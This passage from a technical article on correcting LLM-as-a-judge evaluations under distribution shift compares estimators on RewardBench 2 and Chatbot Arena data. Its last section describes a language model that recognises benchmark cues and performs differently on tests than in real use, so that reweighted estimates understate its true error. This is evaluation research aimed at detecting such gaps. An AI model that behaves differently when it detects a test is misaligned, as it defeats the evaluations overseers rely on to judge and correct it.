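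On real data, they estimated how often people prefer a model's answers to those of its competitors. These are the average errors, in percentage points, with a trained combination of five small judge models as the predictor:

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights alone | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust, classifier weights | 12.9 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
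| Unweighted correction | 10.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| OTROPE | 7.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The first two targets come from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers, and the other two from Chatbot Arena. Weights from a domain classifier gave poor estimates on their own and added little to the doubly robust estimate, which was about as accurate as correcting the judges with unweighted human ratings. Self-normalising the classifier-weighted estimates, which were plain averages, might have helped here too.

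OTROPE's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. For the Chatbot Arena targets, each of the ten repetitions used 1,600 of the same 1,615 rated comparisons, so they are a poor guide to how the results would vary with new data. Using 64 embedding dimensions instead of 128 also raised OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.0 to 7.6 points, compared with 8.1 for the doubly robust estimator.

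The method assumes, in place of overlap, that the judges' errors change smoothly from one embedding to the next. If the source has no examples from a group, as with group C earlier, nearest-neighbour weights treat that group like the closest one in the source, which may be wrong.

Xiang and colleagues check overlap by comparing each target example's distance to the nearest rated example with its distance to the nearest other target example. The ratio of the first distance to the second was about 1 on Chatbot Arena and nearly 6 on RewardBench 2, which they interpret as weaker overlap. But the target examples were only slightly farther from the rated examples on RewardBench 2 than on Chatbot Arena. The ratio was high mainly because the target examples were very close to each other, which near-duplicates may partly explain.

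### If the judge's error rates stay the same

An evaluator who can run a judge model on user traffic can also use the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which needs no importance weights. It assumes that the share of correct answers the judge accepts is the same in both distributions, and that the share of wrong answers it accepts is too. This is label shift, with the judge's verdict as the input and the answer's correctness as the label.

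Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the running example, 83% of the target answers are correct, so the judge accepts 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.3 = 79.8% of them. Solving 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.798 for the accuracy a recovers 83%, or a risk of 0.17. Prediction-powered inference would instead add the judge's average error on the source to its risk estimate on the target, which would give 0.138.

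Landesberg and Narayan tested this correction against their own method. When they changed the share of positive labels in the labelled sample from about 51% to 30%, their method was off by 0.14, while the correction's average bias stayed below 0.007. Without a shift, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with the correction's 0.032.

The correction fails if the judge makes more mistakes on the kinds of prompts that become more common. It may also waste human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough to give the corrected score a lower variance than an estimate made by using the same number of human labels directly on the target.

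### When the model can recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it can tell a test from real use. Suppose every benchmark prompt contains some cue, such as an artificial scenario, that never occurs in user traffic. If the domain classifier's features include the cue, it separates the two samples perfectly and there is no overlap. If the evaluator excludes the cue, the weights look normal, but the conditional loss given the remaining features differs between the source and the target. For example, the model in the running example might err on 5% of A and 25% of B when it recognises a test, and on 10% of A and 35% of B otherwise. The weighted estimate would then be 0.17 and the true risk 0.25, and no check on the inputs would detect the error.

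No choice of features or weights can fix this, because the source has no examples of how the model behaves without the cue. If some test prompts lack the cue, the evaluator can reweight only those, provided they otherwise cover the target distribution. If not, the evaluator needs labels for real conversations, or for tests that the model can't distinguish from them. A domain classifier can help build such tests by showing which differences from real traffic remain, but the model may still detect differences that the classifier misses.
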